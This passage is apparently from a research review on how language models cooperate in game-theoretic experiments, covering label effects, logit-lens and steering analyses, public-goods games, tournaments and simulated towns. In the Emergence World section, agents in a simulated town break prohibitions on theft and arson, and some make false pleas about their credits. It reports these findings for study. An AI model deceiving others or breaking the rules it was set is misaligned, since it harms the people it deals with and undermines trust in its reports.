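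Two other studies support the idea that models rely on familiar wording. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, found that a model that could recognise famous games solved only 34% of anonymous games with two actions per player and 2% of those with five. These were zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, so the result concerns strategic skill, not willingness to cooperate. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) tested cooperation more directly by giving models 490 prisoner's dilemmas with payoffs and no story. Most of the models defected, which is the equilibrium action.

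Neutral labels don't always have this effect. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues labelled the options with arbitrary letters, and GPT-4 refused to forgive a single defection even when they changed the letters. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested newer models, also with randomised neutral labels, and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The word Cooperate can't explain the 71.5% rate, because the prompts didn't offer it as an option. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's claim about labels may well hold for their four models, which date from 2024, but not for language models in general.

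### Reading the choice layer by layer

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also looked inside the models for the effect of the prompt's words. A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers, each of which updates a list of numbers, called activations, for every position in the text. After the last layer, a fixed calculation turns the activations at the final position into a score for each possible next word. The higher a word's score, the more likely the model is to produce it.

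A method called the logit lens applies that last calculation to the activations of an earlier layer. It estimates which word the model would produce if processing stopped there. If the scores for Cooperate and Defect are z_C and z_D, the leaning towards cooperation is

P(Cooperate) = exp(z_C) / (exp(z_C) + exp(z_D)).

This ignores all other words, so the two probabilities add up to one. In the last layer, P(Cooperate) is the model's actual preference between the two words.

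In Llama-3-8B, the reading favoured Defect through about three quarters of the layers, then rose sharply to 95% for Cooperate at layer 30 and fell to 39% at the end. In Llama-3-70B, it peaked at 97% in layer 77 of 80 and ended at 82%. In Qwen2.5-72B, it fell as low as 13% in the middle layers, reached 97% at layer 77 and ended at 59%. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos call the late rise a cooperative override because it reverses an earlier leaning towards Defect, the equilibrium action.

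With the labels Circle and Square, Llama-3-8B's late rise disappeared. The reading for Circle, the cooperative option, peaked at layer 8 and fell to 15% by the last layer. The rise was also missing in all six random games for which the layers were examined. But it was present in the base version of Llama-3-8B, the model before Meta trained it to follow instructions, where it peaked near 99% and never fell back. The leaning therefore seems to come from the text Meta first trained the model on, and the later training appears to have weakened it.

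This evidence is only suggestive, because the lens can be biased towards particular words. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) showed in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that in one model, GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically favoured some words over others until the very end of the network. If it favours Cooperate over Defect in the late layers of Llama-3-8B, the reading will rise there whether or not the model is moving towards cooperation. Changing the labels to Circle and Square would also remove a rise caused by this bias, because the lens would be comparing different words. The readings from the last layer don't have this problem, but they can't show that an override occurred in earlier layers.

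The internal readings also don't predict what the models do. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos removed the game's name, Llama-3-8B went from 2% to 100% cooperation at temperature zero, yet its readings stayed almost the same from layer to layer. In two random dilemmas it cooperated in nearly every round at temperature zero, though its readings showed no late rise. This mismatch may arise partly because the prompts used for the readings lacked the games' chat formatting and contained invented histories. Either way, the measured signal can't be the main cause of the reversal in behaviour, because it barely changed when the behaviour did.

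Lekeas and Stamatopoulos do claim a match across models between the last-layer readings and behaviour under step-by-step reasoning. But they treat Llama-3-70B's Nash distance of 0.00 as full cooperation, when by their own measure it means that both copies always defected:

| | Last-layer leaning towards Cooperate | Nash distance when reasoning | Cooperation rate when reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
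| Llama-3-8B | 39% | 0.04 | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 59% | 0.29 | about 15% |
| Llama-3-70B | 82% | 0.00 | 0% |

The model with the strongest internal leaning towards cooperation cooperated least, so the claimed match does not hold. The readings match the results of the one-word games better, where Llama-3-8B almost always defected and the other two models always cooperated. Three models are too few to establish a pattern in either case.

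Reliably reading information from a model's activations would show only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, had four open-weight models play 144 one-shot games and trained simple classifiers on their activations. In every model, the classifiers could detect which action the payoffs favoured. But only the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model showed a reliable link between the strength of that internal signal and the model's choice after controlling for the payoffs themselves. The base version chose almost identically but did not show this link.

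### Changing the choice from inside

To show that something inside a model causes its choice, researchers have to change it and see whether the choice changes. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos did this in Llama-3-8B. They averaged the model's activations for each of two contrasting sets of prompts and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction, which is a pattern of increases and decreases across the activations.

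They first pushed the activations along this direction at three layers, a technique known as steering. Without steering, the model gave Cooperate a probability of 39%. A push of strength 10 towards cooperation raised this to 82%, and a push of strength 5 the other way lowered it to under 1%. Strong pushes also damaged the model's writing, and at strength 20 it only repeated itself.

A more precise method, clamping, sets the amount of the direction to a fixed value at one layer and one position. If h is the list of activations and v the direction, scaled to length one, clamping replaces h with

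h + (c − h·v)v.

Here h·v is how much of the direction the activations already contain, and c is the amount the researchers choose. As they raised c from −30 to 30 in twenty steps, the probability of Cooperate rose at every step, from 0% to 92.5%, and the model's sentences stayed fluent. This is the study's best evidence that an internal feature can control the choice, but it comes only from the smallest model, which was also the one that defected in the named game.

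The direction is harder to interpret. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos repeated the extraction on three new sets of prompts, the new directions were nearly identical to each other and almost at right angles to the original. Clamping them at 30 gave cooperation probabilities of 8%, 21% and 51%. The extraction was therefore consistent across the new prompts, but the directions it produced didn't control the choice as well as the one from the older prompts.

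Lekeas and Stamatopoulos argue that clamping still sets the original direction apart, but their control experiment, which clamped three random directions, weakens this argument. As c went from −30 to 30, one random direction lowered the probability of Cooperate from 79% to 11%, and another lowered it from 86% to 4%. These effects are almost as large as the original direction's. Their opposite sign matters little, because reversing a random direction gives an equally random one. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos report results for the random directions only at the two extremes of c, so a smooth response at the values in between may still be unique to the original direction.

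*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) gives a more general reason for caution, which is that many different directions can steer a model in nearly the same way. Many changes to a model's activations barely affect its output, so adding one of these changes to a steering direction gives a new direction with nearly the same effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, two methods produced directions for positive sentiment that were more than 90 degrees apart, yet steering with either led to similar text. A direction that changes the model's choice may therefore not be the one the model normally uses to make it.

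The original direction doesn't represent a general willingness to cooperate either. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos applied it to the stag hunt, where two players earn 4 points each if both hunt a stag, a lone stag hunter earns nothing, and anyone who hunts a hare earns 3. Hunting the stag is the cooperative choice, but pushing Llama-3-8B along the "cooperation" direction made it more likely to choose the hare.

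### What the word may tell a player

A label can give players information even when it leaves the payoffs unchanged, so it can be more than a surface cue. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argued that two descriptions are equivalent only if a reader can't infer anything relevant to the choice from which one the speaker uses. An experimenter who calls an option Cooperate may be hinting at what players in this game normally do, and both players can draw that conclusion because they see the same word.

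Neutral wording doesn't remove such expectations in people either. In *What does "clean" really mean?* (2014), Engel and Rand found that people cooperated as much in a neutrally worded prisoner's dilemma as in one presented as a joint effort. Language models also respond to information about their partner. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), six newer models defected in a one-shot dilemma when told they had nothing in common with the other player, and cooperated fully once the stated similarity reached 60% to 80%.

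In a one-shot game, such a hint wouldn't make cooperation more rewarding than defection. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, however, mention many rounds in their prompt without specifying which is the last. The larger models earned 150 points each by cooperating with each other for fifty rounds, whereas mutual defection would have earned them 50 each. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos use "Nash play" for the equilibrium of a single round, but mutual cooperation can also be an equilibrium of a repeated game with an uncertain end. The labels may simply have helped the copies settle on it.

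Games between different models support this reading. When a larger model played the named game against Llama-3-8B, both soon defected. The Nash distances of 0.07 to 0.09 mean that the two players together made only about four cooperative choices in fifty rounds. Any two larger models cooperated in every round. The larger models saw the same labels in both cases, so they must have been responding to their partner's moves. This effect isn't visible in self-play, because a model that opens with cooperation is playing a copy that does the same. A perfect score over fifty rounds may therefore reflect a cooperative first move and a habit of returning cooperation.

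Internal readings from Llama-3-8B, however, suggest that the word is more than a clue about the opponent. In the invented histories used for these readings, the opponent had defected fifty times, so a label should have added almost nothing to what a player expects. The model still gave Cooperate a probability of 36% to 39%, compared with 15% for the same action under the name Circle. But Llama-3-8B rarely cooperated in the named game, so the larger models need the same test. An experimenter could show them fifty defections under each pair of labels and record the moves they actually make.

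## The view that each model has its own stable way of playing

Models play very differently even when they read the same prompt, so wording alone can't explain the differences. The models that Affonso tested received the same neutrally labelled rules, yet GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated and Claude Opus 4.6 usually did. Affonso also had models play against the same simple programs with fixed strategies, so differences between models could not come from their opponents.

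One explanation is that every model acquires a way of playing during training and carries it from game to game. If so, the difference in cooperation between two models should persist when the same game is presented with a different story, and the models that cooperate most in one game should also cooperate most in others.

### A public-goods game with rewards and punishments

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025) tests seven models in a public-goods game in which agents can pay to reward or punish each other. Each game has seven copies of one model and lasts 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joins one of two groups and decides how many of its 20 tokens to put into that group's pot. The pot grows by a factor of 1.6, and the members share it equally. In a group of seven, an agent therefore gets back only 0.23 tokens for each token it contributes.

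One of the groups also allows sanctions, so its members can spend a token to add 1 to another member's earnings or take 3 away. The agents see what everyone did in the last five rounds, but they can't talk, and the program shuffles their numbers every round so nobody can build a reputation. The prompt explains the rules but doesn't give the agents a goal.

The table counts a decision as free-riding if the agent contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

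| | Average contribution (of 20) | Free-riding decisions | Choices of the sanctioning group | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 100% | 5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% | 5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 70% | 1 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% | 5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43% | 5 |
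| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 48% | 1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% | 5 |

The bottom five rows are all reasoning models, which OpenAI trained to work through a problem before answering. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran these games in early 2025, so the figures are dated, but the gap between the top and bottom rows is very large for a single prompt. People who played the original version of this game contributed 18.3 tokens on average, about as much as Llama-3.3-70B. To enforce cooperation, however, people punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the opposite.

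Most of o1-mini's contributions were either small or large, which its average doesn't show. It contributed 5 tokens or fewer 69% of the time and 15 or more 24% of the time. Its agents may have contributed heavily in the sanctioning group, which they chose 28% of the time, and little outside it, but the published averages don't separate the groups. One o1-mini agent started in the sanctioning group and contributed 10 tokens. The other agents punished it so heavily that it lost about 11 tokens that round. It then moved to the group without sanctions and contributed nothing. At least in this case, free-riding was a response to events rather than a fixed habit.

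Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues then varied the rules for the top and bottom models, with one run per variation. They changed the growth of the pot, the cost and force of punishment, and the number of tokens each model had to give. Llama-3.3-70B contributed between 86% and 95% of its tokens in every variation, and o1-mini between 7% and 50%. However, o1-mini gave about 5 tokens when it had 10, 5 when it had 20 and 6 when it had 40, so it may have been anchoring on a number rather than deciding what share to give.

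### The same game as a community project

To test the effect of wording, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues described the game as a community project, in which the agents are community members who invest in the project and choose between an "Independent Group" and an "Accountable Group". The mechanics stayed the same, and each of the two models played one run.

Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.79 tokens on average, compared with 18.71 before. o1-mini contributed somewhat more than before, and its share of free-riding decisions fell from 69.3% to 45.7%. Llama-3.3-70B still contributed much more than o1-mini, which would have averaged only 13.1 tokens even if every free-rider had given the maximum of 5 tokens and every other agent all 20.

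This is evidence for lasting differences, but the test was easy to pass. The new prompt tells agents that their success depends on how well the group collaborates, which pushes them towards cooperation. Llama-3.3-70B already gave 94% of its tokens, so it could hardly give more. A story about rival investors would have been more informative, because it might have lowered Llama's contributions. The two models also came from opposite ends of the table, so the gap between them was the least likely to close. Most of the others averaged between 9 and 15 tokens, and nobody has checked whether their order stays the same under a new story.

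### Fingerprints in prisoner's dilemma tournaments

A player's cooperation rate also depends on its opponents, so it describes the player's strategy only crudely. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, therefore measured what they call a strategic fingerprint, which is how often a player cooperates after a round in which both players cooperated, it alone cooperated, it alone defected, or both defected. Tit-for-tat has the fingerprint 1, 0, 1, 0.

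They ran seven tournaments, each of them once. Most began with 24 players, two copies each of ten classic programs and two language models. Everybody played everybody else, and strategies that scored above average gained copies for the next of five phases. The language models received identical prompts, which stated the payoffs and told them to maximise their total score. The main difference between tournaments was the chance that a match would end after each round:

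| Chance of ending | Google's model | Cooperation | OpenAI's model | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 63.1% | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 80.9% |
| 25% | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 47.3% | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 80.2% |
| 10% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.2% | GPT-4o-mini | 87.6% |
| 25% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.8% | GPT-4o-mini | 87.1% |
| 75% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | GPT-4o-mini | 95.7% |
| 10%, with random players added each phase | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.4% | GPT-4o-mini | 87.3% |
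| 10%, mostly language models | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.5% | GPT-4o-mini | 95.7% |

OpenAI's models cooperated more than Google's in all seven tournaments. According to Payne and Alloui-Cros, the fingerprints show that Gemini 2.5 Flash retaliated and exploited cooperative opponents, while GPT-4o-mini was more forgiving. Claude 3 Haiku, which played only in the last tournament, was the most forgiving and cooperated 95.8% of the time. These are all older models, so the results don't describe the three companies' current ones.

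The contrast is clearest in the 75% tournament, where the chance of another round was one quarter. With these payoffs, reciprocity can make cooperation worthwhile only if that chance is at least one half. Gemini 2.5 Flash defected almost every time and grew from 2 copies to 16, while GPT-4o-mini kept cooperating and was extinct after two phases. Given the same prompt, GPT-4o-mini nearly always opened with cooperation and Gemini nearly always with defection. GPT-4o-mini's high cooperation rate is weak evidence of forgiveness, because roughly three quarters of the 120 or so moves it made were opening moves.

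The more constant model does not necessarily have the clearer disposition. Gemini's cooperation fell from 85% to 77% to 2% as the horizon shortened, as one would expect from a player that weighs the payoffs. GPT-4o-mini's cooperation barely changed and then rose. It may cooperate out of habit, regardless of the incentives, or out of concern for the other player. A player who cooperates gives up 2 points and adds 3 to the opponent's score if the opponent cooperates, or gives up 1 and adds 4 if the opponent defects. A player who valued the opponent's points at least two thirds as much as its own would therefore cooperate whatever the horizon. Changing the payoffs, rather than the length of the game, could separate these explanations.

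The fingerprints also seem specific to models rather than companies. At the same two horizons, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 22 and 30 percentage points more than Gemini 1.5 Flash, but differed from GPT-4o-mini by only 2 and 10 points. OpenAI's models have varied too. GPT-4, which is also no longer current, was the unforgiving player that Akata and colleagues described.

In one prompt variant, Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 in advance that its opponent would defect once and then always cooperate. GPT-4 defected in every round. This is consistent with the same unforgiving style, but it is also the best reply to an opponent who will cooperate whatever happens. Because the variant changed the information given to GPT-4, the result can't show that GPT-4 is unforgiving regardless of wording.

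### Societies that diverge over generations

Small differences between models may grow when copies learn from each other. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, studied this with the donor game. Twelve copies of one model start with 10 units each. In each of 12 rounds, the program pairs them up, and one agent in each pair decides how much to give the other, who receives twice that amount. No pair meets twice, so a donor gains from giving only if other agents reward a good reputation. Donors can see what the recipient gave the last time it was the donor, and what its partner in that round had given before.

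After the last round, the richer half survives. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies, write their own versions, and join the next generation. Vallinder and Hughes ran this process for ten generations, five times for each of three models, all now outdated. Societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet grew richer on average over the generations, those of Gemini 1.5 Flash showed little reliable change, and those of GPT-4o grew slightly poorer in every run. An early GPT-4o agent planned to start by giving 20% of its units, and one in the tenth generation planned to start with 6%. The corresponding Claude agents planned to start with 40% and 62%.

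The measure of success, average wealth after the last round, makes the differences look larger than they are. Donations double each time they change hands, so wealth compounds. The agents would end with about 394 units each if every donor always gave half, and about 931 if every donor always gave 60%.

Two of the five Claude 3.5 Sonnet societies also failed to build cooperation. Their first generations gave 44% and 47% on average, compared with 50%, 53% and 54% in the three successful societies. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a society needs a certain level of initial generosity to avoid collapse. If so, chance differences in the first generation can determine whether a society succeeds, even when the model is the same. Three successes for Claude and none for GPT-4o is also weak evidence by itself that the models differ, because an equally lopsided split would occur about one time in six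 if both were equally likely to succeed.

The differences between models did persist under some changes to the rules. When donations grew by a factor of 1.5 or 3 instead of 2, Claude's societies still improved and GPT-4o's still declined. When donors could pay to destroy a recipient's wealth, Gemini's agents did so in 14% of encounters and became poorer, while Claude's did so in fewer than 0.1%.

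The cause of the change from one generation to the next is less clear. Selection may have favoured agents that rewarded generosity. But new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Repeated rewriting of the advice could therefore have made the societies diverge even if survival had been random. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) addresses this problem in another setting by adding a neutral condition without selection. A bias in rewriting would still be a lasting difference between models, but in how they edit advice rather than how they treat a partner.

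### The simulated towns of 2026

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), a study from the company Emergence AI, placed newer models together in towns for much longer. Each town had ten agents with different roles, such as engineer or conflict mediator. They could move around, talk, trade credits, vote on rules, punch, steal and commit arson. The rules prohibited such crimes, and agents that ran out of energy died. Four towns each ran on a single model for 15 days, and a fifth mixed all four models. The crime counts come from Emergence AI's blog post, also titled *Emergence World*. The last column counts agents' pleas for credits that the town's ledger showed to be false.

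| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | False pleas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 7 |

Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times, although Fortune (2026) described the project as five simulations. They don't say how many times, and their figures come from one run per town that they considered representative. They report that each town's broad outcome was the same across its runs, while the exact numbers varied. This consistency makes pure luck an unlikely explanation for such extreme contrasts. It doesn't support a ranking, and Akkil and colleagues say they make no statistical claims about one. The ten agents in a town also affect each other constantly, so each run is closer to one observation than to ten.

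Not all of the outcomes reflect how cooperative the agents were. GPT-5-mini's agents committed almost no crimes but died within a week because they failed to do what was necessary to survive, which looks like incompetence rather than selfishness. Claude's agents broke no prohibition on violence or theft, yet they told the most verified lies about their wealth, typically by claiming to have no credits and asking others for one. They had more time to lie than Grok's agents, whose town died out in about four days, but Gemini's town also lasted all 15 days and had far fewer verified lies of this kind. Whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 looks like the most cooperative model therefore depends on which behaviour one counts.

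The mixed town tests whether the models behaved the same way in different company. The table shows crimes as a share of all actions.

| | In its own town | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

Gemini remained the most criminal and Claude the least, as the stable-trait view predicts. Grok's rate fell by nine tenths, which that view doesn't predict, although the figure for its own town covers only four days. There were also large differences within one model. Two of the three Gemini agents in the mixed town committed 114 and 102 crimes, and the third committed 3. Their roles and experiences differed, so a single number for "how Gemini plays" would describe none of them well. (The paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237 crimes in the mixed town, against 352 in the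 blog post.)

### Model or prompt template?

All five towns used the same rules and instructions. This matters because a model's response to one prompt is not the same as its tendency across prompts. Let y(m, f) be the cooperation rate of model m under wording f, and split it into four parts:

y(m, f) = μ + a(m) + b(f) + c(m, f).

Here μ is the overall average, a(m) is how far the model departs from it across wordings, b(f) is the effect of a wording on every model, and c(m, f) is the additional effect of that wording on that model. A model has a stable way of playing only if a(m) is large compared with c(m, f). An experiment with one wording measures only the sum of a(m) and c(m, f), and repeating it can't separate them.

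| | Models | Wordings | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-goods game | 7 | 1, and a second for two models | mostly 5 per model, 1 per retelling |
| Tournaments | 5 | 1 | 1 per tournament |
| Donor game | 3 | 1 | 5 per model |
| Towns | 4 | 1 | several per town |

The community-project test varied both the model and the wording, so their effects can be roughly compared. Averaged over the two versions, o1-mini's share of free-riding decisions was 57.5 percentage points higher than Llama-3.3-70B's. The gap changed by 23.6 points between versions. The average difference between the models was therefore larger than the change due to wording, at least for these two models and two cooperative descriptions. For comparison, changing the layout of a persona changed GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by 75 points.

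A prompt template can make a model seem to have a consistent style of play. If the template leads a model to misread the payoff table or lose track of the game's history, the model will make the same mistake in every run. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), which tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, found that how well a model understood the prompt and how its memory was formatted both mattered, especially for weaker models.

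The choice of template can also hide how much a model's style depends on the prompt. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports that instructions strongly influence how models play the prisoner's dilemma. Its researchers tried several prompts in a pilot and kept the one that gave the most consistent results. This makes a tournament easier to repeat, but it leaves out prompts that might have changed how the models played. *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* instead recommends varying prompts, roles and payoffs to see what remains stable.

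Models may also differ in how much the wording affects them. In *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025), Llama 3 and GPT-4o each had broadly similar results across languages, while other models varied more. Even GPT-4o's players cooperated more in French than in Arabic or Mandarin under some conditions. A useful profile of a model would therefore give how much its results vary with wording as well as their average.

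### Whether rankings carry over to other games

Researchers have tested some of the same models in different games, and models that cooperate in one often don't in another. GPT-4o kept the GovSim fishery alive in every run and even fished too little, but in the donor game its societies gave less and less. In the named prisoner's dilemma, Llama-3-8B cooperated in only 2% of rounds, while Qwen2.5 models larger than 7B cooperated in every round. But in *The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games*, where a group must contribute before anyone earns a return, Llama-3-8B cooperated successfully and Qwen2.5-7B tended to free-ride. Even within GovSim, the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus reversed between the fishery and the pasture.

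In these comparisons, the prompts differ along with the games, because each team wrote its own prompts. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues tried to measure a more general tendency by hiding the payoffs of a shared-resource game. Their agents have to infer the effects of harvesting and punishing from experience, so they can't just recall a strategy for a familiar payoff table. The team varied whether resources were rich or scarce and whether agents started out altruistic or selfish, and still found systematic differences between models. Showing that these differences are general traits would require the same models to keep their order in a quite different game.

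GPT-4o-mini shows that a ranking of models by cooperation in one game can be a poor guide to another. It contributed three quarters of its tokens in the public-goods game and never free-rode, and it cooperated in about nine of ten moves in the tournaments. But groups of GPT-4o-mini agents emptied the GovSim lake of fish in the first month of every run. They may have misjudged the sustainable catch rather than been unwilling to cooperate.

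## The view that models fail to cooperate because they misjudge consequences

Piatti and colleagues suggest that most models overfish in GovSim because they can't work out how their catches will affect the lake in later months. Greed alone explains this behaviour poorly, because when a group empties the lake in the first month, every member ends up poorer than if the group had shown restraint. If Piatti and colleagues are right, better foresight should make the models cooperate.

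An agent may overfish a shared lake because it doesn't foresee that the fish stock will collapse or because it doesn't care. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have asked models about the consequences, told them the consequences, and put them in games where acting selfishly gains them nothing.

### Four skill tests

Piatti and colleagues tested each model outside the game by giving it the rules of GovSim and a stock of N tons, with N between 10 and 100, and asking it questions. Each test had 150 problems per story. The table gives the fishery version of each question and the R² between a model's accuracy and its average survival time. R² is the share of the variation in survival time that a linear fit on accuracy accounts for.

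| Test | Question | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Next month's stock | If each fisherman catches M tons, how many tons will there be next month? | 0.69 |
| Own catch | How many tons would you catch this month? | 0.92 |
| Safe limit, with a hint | If all catch the same amount, how much can each take and still leave N tons next month? | 0.76 |
| Safe limit, no hint | How much can each fisherman take and still leave N tons next month? | 0.82 |

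The correct answer for next month's stock is 2(N − 5M), capped at 100, and the safe limit is N/10 per agent. For an agent's own catch, any amount from zero to the safe limit counts as correct.

The own-catch test has the highest R² but reveals the least about foresight, because it repeats the harvest question from the game. Most groups that collapsed did so in the first month, before any discussion, so the test and the game measure almost the same decision. A greedy model that understood the lake perfectly would fail both, but it could still pass the other tests, which have factual answers.

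The own-catch test is also harder than the game in one respect, because an agent that always takes 10 tons can sustain a full lake forever but would fail every problem with a smaller stock. This may be why GPT-4o chose a safe catch in only 53% of the fishery problems, though its lakes never collapsed in the game.

### What the correlations can and cannot show

All four correlations have p-values below 0.001, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. However, eleven of the sixteen models lasted less than two months on average, so the fitted lines mainly reflect the difference between those eleven and the five that did better. Larger and newer models tend to be better at arithmetic, at following long instructions and at keeping track of a conversation. Any of these abilities could help a group survive, and so could a more cautious style acquired in training. Researchers could check whether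 scores on an unrelated exam, such as one in medicine, predict survival just as well. If they did, the skill tests would be measuring general ability rather than foresight.

The scores of individual models are more informative. These are from the fishery:

| | Next month's stock | Own catch | Safe limit, with hint | Safe limit, no hint | Months survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 53% | 97% | 100% | 12.0 |
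| Claude 3 Opus | 50% | 35% | 98% | 71% | 9.6 |
| Qwen-110B | 78% | 45% | 94% | 66% | 6.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 68% | 1% | 61% | 1% | 1.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 16% | 4% | 100% | 76% | 1.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 52% | 0% | 9% | 3% | 1.0 |

In all three stories, every model that solved fewer than half of the no-hint problems survived four months or less on average. Being able to work out the limit may therefore be necessary for survival, but it is not sufficient. Llama-3-70B found the safe limit in every problem with the hint and in three quarters of those without it, but it emptied the lake in the first month of every run. Claude 3 Opus did the same in the river story, where it answered at least 99% of the safe-limit problems correctly. These models could do the calculation when asked, but they either didn't do it when choosing a catch or didn't act on the result.

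The tests are also imperfect measures of skill. Llama-3-70B scored 16% on the question about next month's stock, which requires easier arithmetic than the one about the safe limit. In the river story, the question is how polluted the water will be, but the published formula gives the share that will be clean, so some models may have lost marks for correct answers.

Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, ran similar tests on newer models. Four agents share a pool worth $120, and whatever they leave doubles each round, up to $120. When all four agents had equal power, six models' accuracy at choosing a safe amount correlated with their survival (R² = 0.55, p = 0.091). That correlation depends heavily on OpenAI's o4-mini, which scored 82% and lasted 8.8 rounds on average. The other five models scored 86% or more and survived all twelve rounds.

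In another version, one agent is a king who moves last and may take everything that remains. GPT-4o-mini answered every question about safe amounts correctly, but as king it took 96% of what the others left, and the pool collapsed after one round. Borah concludes that such collapses result from the dominant agent's behaviour rather than a failure of reasoning.

The payoffs make this look less like clever selfishness. All four agents together earned about $42 in these games, so the king can't have earned more than that. With equal power, GPT-4o-mini agents earned about $258 each. Borah also had the models choose between taking the maximum at once and a sustainable strategy that pays more over several rounds. All six, including GPT-4o-mini, chose the sustainable strategy at least 92% of the time. Yet GPT-4o-mini played a much worse strategy as king.

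Agents can also reject a solution they found themselves. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, agents wrote laws that would have saved the group and then voted them down. More extensive reasoning partly reduced the problem. Some of the laws removed members from the group, so agents may have voted against them out of concern for those members rather than selfishness or poor foresight.

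### The universalization prompt

If models overfish because they don't think about the consequences, pointing out those consequences should help. Piatti and colleagues tried this with universalization, which means judging an action by asking what would happen if everybody did it. An agent planning to take as many fish as it can would have to imagine all five agents doing the same, and should then see that the fish population would collapse.

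They added a statement to each agent's memory instead of asking the agents to imagine this. In the fishery, the statement included the warning that "if everyone fishes more than F tons, the lake population will shrink next month". F is the sustainability threshold for the current stock, and the program updates it as the stock changes.

The number in the fishery prompt was almost certainly each agent's share of that threshold, although Piatti and colleagues define the threshold as the group's total catch, which is 50 tons for a full lake. The pollution version gives the limit as 10 widgets per factory owner, and several models given the fishery version caught almost exactly 10 tons per agent each month. If the fishery prompt had given the group total, agents who read it as a personal limit would have been free to take 50 tons each.

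The sentence increased survival by four months on average and each agent's total catch by 29 units (p < 0.001 for both). These averages exclude Claude 3 Opus, which was too expensive to test again, and two cases in which the group already survived the full year. The effect varied greatly between models and stories. The table shows the average number of months survived without and with the sentence:

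| | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-110B | 6.6 → 12.0 | 3.2 → 12.0 | 3.6 → 12.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.0 → 12.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 12.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1.0 → 12.0 | 1.0 → 10.4 | 1.0 → 2.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1.0 → 12.0 | 1.0 → 1.2 | 1.2 → 1.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 |

In two of the stories, Llama-3-70B went from failing every run to succeeding in every run, but it did no better in the pasture story. It could calculate the safe limit in all three, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain the difference. The wording of the pasture sentence might, because it mentions both a number of flocks per shepherd and "10 hectares of grass" without making clear whose grass that is.

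Curvo and colleagues repeated the test in the fishery with three runs per model. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 rose from 1 month to 12, both Llama-3 models rose from 2 months to 12, and Mistral-7B rose from 1 month to 6.7. The two Llama-2 models they tested stayed at 1 month, so being given the answer doesn't help a model that can't connect it with its own catch.

The reproduction's text says that Qwen2.5-7B did worse with the sentence, but its tables show the model's survival rising from 1.0 to 7.7 months, with one of three runs lasting the year. The tables are more likely to be right, because the model's catch also more than doubled.

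### The number or the principle?

These gains don't show that the models reasoned morally. The added sentence prompts each agent to think about what happens if everyone takes too much, but it also gives the result of the calculation that many models had failed to make. An agent could preserve the lake by copying that number and ignoring the word "everyone".

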